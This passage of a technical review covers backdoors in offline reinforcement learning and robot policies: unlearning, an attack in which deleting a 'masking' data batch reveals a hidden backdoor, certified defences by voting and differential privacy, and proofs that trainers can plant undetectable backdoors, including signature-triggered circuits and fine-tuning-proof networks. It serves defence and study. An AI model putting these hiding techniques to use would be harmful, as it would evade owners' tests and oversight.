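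Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, used a dataset in which 30 of 130 demonstrations taught a robot arm to release a cup in the wrong place and topple it. They edited one trained policy to steer it towards correct actions at the point where the correct and incorrect behaviours diverge. The edited policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while a retrained policy succeeded in all 20. But where the behaviours diverge, the edit closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original policy's actions and a retrained policy's. A membership test, which checks whether a model trained on particular data, still identified the deleted demonstrations perfectly.

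An owner worried about backdoors can ignore the membership test, but the difference in actions matters, because ordinary trials like these couldn't show whether an edit had removed a triggered behaviour.

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, edit OpenVLA's vision layers, connecting layers and action layers in turn, because removing a visual cue from one part may leave the unwanted action stored in another. On real-robot data, the policy edited with their method had a task success rate of 78%. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the deleted examples wrong, scored the same on forgetting but had a success rate of only 40%. Ranjan and Polyzou caution that their method doesn't provide certified erasure and that forgotten behaviour can return when the weights are stored at lower numerical precision. An owner who compresses a policy should therefore test the compressed version.

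### Deleting the records that hide a backdoor

In *UBA-ORL*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues studied an attack that uses data deletion to bring out a backdoor. The attacker contributes one batch of trajectories that teaches the backdoor and another that masks it. A policy trained on both reacts less to the trigger. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the masking batch, and the backdoor emerges when the owner does so.

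Similar attacks on image classifiers came first. In *ReVeil* (2025), the provider checks the model for poisoning after training, and the deletion request then restores the backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) uses images with correct labels.

Wang and colleagues tested three algorithms on Hopper and Walker2D, with the trigger present for up to ten consecutive steps. The trigger reduced return by an average of 10.1% before they deleted the masking batch, and by 33.5% after they deleted it and retrained from scratch. As a control, they trained other agents after deleting the same number of clean trajectories instead. The last two columns of the table show the return lost to the trigger after each kind of deletion.

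| Agent | Return before deletion, without / with trigger | Return after deleting the mask, without / with trigger | Loss before | Loss after deleting the mask | Loss after deleting clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 3,646 / 3,473 | 3,637 / 2,703 | 173 | 934 | 244 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3,443 / 2,780 | 3,595 / 1,969 | 663 | 1,626 | 405 |
| Hopper, IQL | 3,600 / 2,664 | 2,825 / 1,715 | 936 | 1,110 | 787 |
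| Walker2D, TD3+BC | 3,272 / 3,141 | 3,116 / 2,330 | 131 | 786 | 219 |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 1,716 / 1,822 | 2,654 / 1,777 | −106 | 877 | −303 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,712 / 1,494 | 1,438 / 974 | 218 | 464 | −154 |

On average, the trigger lowered performance by 336 points before any deletion, 966 after the masking records were deleted, and 200 when clean data was deleted instead. The larger drop therefore seems to come from losing the masking records, not from having less data.

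Some of the results are weak. The trigger already reduced the IQL agent's return on Hopper by 26.0% before the deletion, so the backdoor was hardly hidden. Deleting the mask increased this loss by only 174 points, while the return without the trigger fell by 775. With a 20-step trigger, this agent lost about 44% of its return both before and after the deletion.

The BCQ agent on Walker2D had the largest rise in percentage terms, 39.2 points, but its triggered return barely changed. Nearly all of the rise came from its return without the trigger, which increased by 938. Shifts of this size could be ordinary variation between training runs, and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs.

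The experiments also favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues chose the mix of poison and mask separately for each agent, although their attacker isn't supposed to know the victim's algorithm. The poison and mask together made up 10% of the dataset, or 15% in one case, so the attacker would have to be a major contributor.

Approximate unlearning also exposed the backdoor. When TrajDeleter replaced retraining, the loss rose by 14.4 to 35.7 percentage points in the three cases tested, reaching 25.1% to 33.4%. Wang and colleagues report that this was 69% to 91% of the rise seen with retraining, and suggest that some influence of the mask remained. But the masking records also contain the trigger, and TrajDeleter teaches a policy to act badly in the states it deletes, so some of the damage might come from TrajDeleter itself. Deleting masking records from a dataset that never contained the backdoor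 batch would test this.

### Handling a deletion request

*UBA-ORL* assumes that a contributor can have one chosen batch deleted while another stays in the dataset. If the owner deletes either all of a contributor's data or none of it, the attack as described isn't possible. An owner who receives a request to delete part of a contributor's data, and doesn't fully trust that contributor, should therefore consider removing everything they supplied. This loses some useful data if the contributor is honest, and it fails if an attacker uploaded the two batches under different names.

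Screening deletion requests won't catch every attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers in which the deleted samples are unaltered, so they contain nothing suspicious.

The owner should also treat the policy produced by a deletion as new and repeat the acceptance test, checking triggered behaviour both before and after the deletion. Wang and colleagues suggest such audits but haven't tried them. If the owner has candidate triggers, it's worth testing them on several schedules. On Walker2D with TD3+BC, a trigger every 50 steps reduced return by 34.6% before the deletion but by only 1.8% after it, so a test with that schedule would have exposed the backdoor before the deletion but missed it afterwards.

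An owner who doesn't know the trigger could test the old and new policies on the records that the contributor leaves behind, which contain the trigger in *UBA-ORL*. The owner would run both policies on the states in those records and compare their actions. Policies differ between training runs anyway, so the owner would also need a control policy, retrained after deleting the same number of trajectories from trusted contributors. If the new policy's actions on the suspect records differ from the old policy's much more than the control's do, the owner should withhold the new policy and inspect those records.

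## What can be proved about resisting or detecting backdoors?

An owner who trains a policy can prove limits on the harm that a small amount of altered data can do, but a malicious trainer can provably build some models with backdoors that no efficient test will find. The guarantees for policies mostly concern ordinary conditions without a trigger, and the proofs of undetectable backdoors are for classifiers.

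### Certificates from voting

A certificate is a proven limit on the effect of poisoning. It guarantees that if an attacker altered at most r trajectories or transitions, the policy still takes the same action in a given state, or its expected return stays above some bound. The owner doesn't have to find the poison, but needs a reason to believe the attacker altered no more than r, such as knowing how many trajectories came from strangers.

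Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, obtain certificates by letting many policies vote:

1. A hash of each trajectory's contents assigns it to one of u parts of the dataset.
2. The owner trains a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, the agent takes the action with the most votes. A fixed order of actions breaks ties.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The number of changes that the result can tolerate is therefore

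K = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 34 of 50 policies vote to brake, 12 to steer left and 4 to accelerate, and ties go to braking. Then K = 11. If 11 votes switch from braking to steering left, the count is 23 to 23 and the car still brakes, but a twelfth switch would make it steer left. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. Altering up to five existing trajectories therefore cannot change the action.

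The calculation works for any observation, including one with a trigger. If 34 policies vote to brake when a white patch appears, and the attacker edited no more than five trajectories, then policies trained on the unaltered data would also have braked. But if the attacker edited a thousand trajectories, all 50 policies may have learned the backdoor and vote for the bad action, so a wide margin is no evidence that the data are clean.

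The number of policies also limits how many changes the method can tolerate, which is at most u/2 for u policies. Even if every vote were unanimous, tolerating edits to 5% of the trajectories would require splitting the data into parts of only about five trajectories each, and tolerating edits to 10% would require parts of two or three.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on Highway, a driving simulator. Simple voting among 50 policies trained by DQN, a standard algorithm for discrete actions, scored 10.95 on Freeway, 60 on Breakout and 29.1 on Highway. A single policy trained on all the data scored 12.0, 98 and 28.9. The Breakout gap is uncertain because the single policy's score had a standard deviation of 117.

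A variant of the method pools the policies' votes over several recent states. In one example, six policies split three to three in the current state, which tolerates no changes, but the count over the last seven states is 36 to 6, which tolerates two. Pooling might also weaken a trigger that lasts one step, because the other states in the window are normal. It suits tasks where the right action rarely changes. On Highway, pooling over four states cut the return to 13.4.

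Wu and colleagues bound the return by working out which actions the attacker could force in each state, following every possible path, and taking the lowest total reward. This requires discrete actions, a fixed starting state and an environment without randomness. The number of paths grows so fast that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

An owner can't take a vote on torques in this way, but could use the median torque for each joint. With 51 policies, changing 11 outputs can move the median from the 26th of the original values to no lower than the 15th and no higher than the 37th. This limit is useful if the policies roughly agree.

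### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible policies,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small probability, not the trigger. When both numbers are small, the policy reveals little about whether a particular record was in the dataset. For the same reason, one poisoned record can't change the policy much.

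Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this property into certificates. During training, they limit the size of each transition's gradient and add random noise to every update. To protect against altered trajectories, they limit each trajectory's whole contribution instead. If returns lie between 0 and b, the expected return J then satisfies

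J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε_r) (J(clean) − bδ_r)

where ε_r and δ_r are the privacy values for datasets that differ in r records.

In the simplest case, δ is zero and ε_r is r times the value for one record. With ε = 0.01 per trajectory and a clean return of 100, the bound is 90 for 10 altered trajectories, 50 for 69, and 14 for 200. The method works with continuous actions and random environments, which the path search can't handle.

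On Half-Cheetah, a policy trained with a noise level of 2 scored 87.0 on clean data. The certified bound was 48.8 if an attacker altered 200 of the 2,000 trajectories, and 23.2 for 400. Reversing the sign of the rewards in 200 and 400 trajectories left returns of 68.5 and 61.0, respectively. The bound covers the worst possible attack, so a cleverer attacker might do more damage than reversing rewards did.

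For discrete actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 noisy policies and use their votes to estimate each action's probability. Ignoring δ again, the certificate holds if e^(−ε_r) times the winner's probability exceeds e^(ε_r) times the runner-up's. With three possible actions and their 99.9% confidence level, 50 identical votes show only that the winner's probability is at least 0.85 and that no other action's exceeds 0.15. With ε = 0.01 per trajectory, the certificate would then tolerate 87 changes. Like the vote certificate, this one can apply to an observation with a trigger.

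### How much poison do the certificates tolerate?

The table compares the return certificates. The first four rows give the amount of poisoning at which the certified loss of return is still less than half. The clean returns for the Atari games come from DQN. The two groups used different episode lengths, so returns are comparable only within a row.

| Method and task | Altered trajectories tolerated | Clean return, ordinary training | Clean return, with the defence |
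|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Freeway | About 10 of 121,892 (0.008%) | 12.0 | 10.95 |
| Wu and colleagues, Breakout | About 16 of 209,049 (0.0075%) | 98 | 60 |
| Liu and colleagues, Freeway | About 70 of 976 (7.17%) | 20.1 | 16.0 to 16.9, depending on noise |
| Liu and colleagues, Breakout | About 75 of 3,648 (2.05%) | 385 | 268 to 367, depending on noise |
| Liu and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 200 of 2,000 (10%), with a certified loss of 44% | 96.5 | 87.0 |

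On Freeway, differential privacy tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories. As a percentage of the dataset, it tolerates about 900 times as much, because Liu and colleagues used a much smaller dataset.

The Half-Cheetah result does not cover the poisoning rates of 5% to 10% used in experiments on offline reinforcement learning, because those experiments count transitions rather than trajectories, and *BAFFLE*'s poison reaches nearly every trajectory. Certificates for individual transitions tolerate much less poisoning. On Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset of two million transitions, their action certificates for DQN with a noise level of 2 tolerated an average of 146 altered transitions, or 0.007%, while a 5% poisoning rate would alter 100,000. They report that return certificates tolerate about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories, which would be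 roughly 700 transitions on Freeway.

Certificates are better suited to attacks that concentrate the poison in a few trajectories, such as Huang and colleagues' attack, which poisons five of 500 demonstrations. But they require the owner to run the training, and in that attack the attacker controls it.

### Return when the trigger is present

A bound on return in the ordinary environment doesn't limit the loss when an attacker inserts triggers. A Half-Cheetah policy that scored 87 normally and 5 with the trigger would still satisfy the bound of 48.8. An owner with a simulator can also measure a finished policy's ordinary return, so the bound is more useful before training, for deciding how much untrusted data to accept.

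The differential-privacy bound looks easy to extend to the return a policy earns when a trigger is present. Differential privacy limits the change in any quantity that depends only on the policy, so J could be the return with a particular trigger on a particular schedule. The bound would then start from the return of a cleanly trained policy under the same trigger. That return could be fairly high, since Gong and colleagues' single-step triggers did little harm to clean agents. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger would have to estimate the worst case over all plausible triggers. Liu and colleagues' attacks had no trigger, so they don't test this extension.

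Bharti and colleagues' subspace theorem does bound triggered return, but only if the trigger lies entirely in the directions that the projection discards.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a buyer who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as a bank that orders a loan-approval model. They prove that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody can detect the change just by running it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Much of cryptography depends on them.

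A trainer can plant a backdoor by adding a circuit that overrides the classifier's output whenever part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. With the secret key, the trainer can sign a loan application, for example, by changing its least significant digits. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even with access to the weights. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker.

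Another of their constructions uses random Fourier features, a method that fills a hidden layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. The trainer follows the method exactly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and training data. A similar backdoor for a network with one layer of random ReLU units relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

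These theorems concern classifiers with two possible outputs. The signature construction should carry over to policies, because the circuit can override an action as easily as a label. A tester without the key who ran the backdoored policy in an efficient simulator would then see the same episodes as with the original policy, however many they ran. Any difference would give the tester an input on which the two policies disagree, and finding such an input without the key is infeasible.

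On a real robot, the attacker would struggle to deliver the signature, because sensor noise would corrupt its digits unless the attacker added error correction. A plain blue mug can't encode a signature. The random-feature theorem doesn't apply directly to most offline-trained policies, because their training changes every layer.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but has a zero gradient for every loss. Gradient descent never changes the converted network, so clean fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor. An owner would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

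### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors using known relations between the correct answers to different inputs.

Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 3x, with numbers wrapping round at 100, and an attacker has corrupted the answer for x = 7. To find f(7) without querying it directly, the owner picks a random u and computes f(7 + u) − f(u). If u = 12, this gives 57 − 36 = 21, the correct answer. Each query is at a random point, so it has a 1% chance of hitting the corrupted one. If the owner repeats this five times with new values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in 10,000, though the owner never learns whether the function had a backdoor.

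They prove results of this kind for data whose true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. For labels close to certain Boolean functions, including small decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. The owner only has to run the suspect model. The proofs hold however the attacker built it, but only if the true labels are close to one of these types of function.

For a policy, the correct action would need a similarly simple relation to the observation. That may be roughly true for a controller that balances a robot near upright, where small corrections are nearly proportional to the tilt. It's not plausible for a policy that drives from camera images, since nobody knows a formula that relates the right action in one image to the right actions in random others.

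### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection at run time as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f with two possible outputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong output on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
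4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the permitted type can assign every possible combination of outputs. The defender trains new functions on small samples labelled by the suspect function. Most of these samples contain no input where the suspect function differs from f, so functions trained on them don't learn the backdoor. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function about the current input, the defender rejects the input.

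The condition is very strict for a neural network. A Half-Cheetah policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 72,000 weights. If d were about that large, the bound in the proof would guarantee a 99% success rate only for a backdoor that changed fewer than one input in 100 million. The method would also take exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for every type of function that a fast algorithm can learn. They also prove that no fast defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under these assumptions no fast detector can work on every network that an attacker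 might construct.

A detector can still exploit the structure of simpler models. In a small decision tree with uniformly random inputs, a rule for one rare input needs an unusually long path, so the defender only has to check path lengths.

The positive results don't cover an attack like *BAFFLE*, because they apply only when the trigger is selected at random, and *BAFFLE*'s attacker chooses it. Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

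### Why someone who only poisons data has less power

The cryptographic attacks require control over the function, the weights or the random numbers used in training, and an attacker who only contributes records controls none of these. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can hide.

If training on poisoned labels teaches a model to recognise triggers, the same training procedure can teach a defender's model to recognise them, using no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If a trigger rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it through labels.

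Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had 82% to 87% accuracy on the training examples because they had memorised many of them, but they hadn't learned the rule.

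*BAFFLE* seems to fit the theorem's conditions, since anyone with a list of triggered and normal states could generate suitable bad actions and rewards. The clean-label attack on Car Racing doesn't fit, because the theorem requires the same distribution in training and deployment. The attack's red patch appears in training only on frames where the driver accelerated, but when the policy is deployed, it appears on other frames.

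The theorem also assumes that the defender has representative examples labelled as triggered or normal. The owner of a poisoned dataset has triggered examples but doesn't know which ones they are. Kaneko shows that, once the labels are available, recovering the rule is no harder than planting it, but the owner still has to find the poisoned records. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably be detectable because spectral methods work against it. That reasoning is weaker for policies, because spectral signatures mostly did no better than chance on *BAFFLE*'s agents.

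A buyer who can get the training data can retrain the policy with their own code and random numbers. This rules out backdoors that a trainer hid in the weights or the randomness, but not backdoors that the policy learns from the data.
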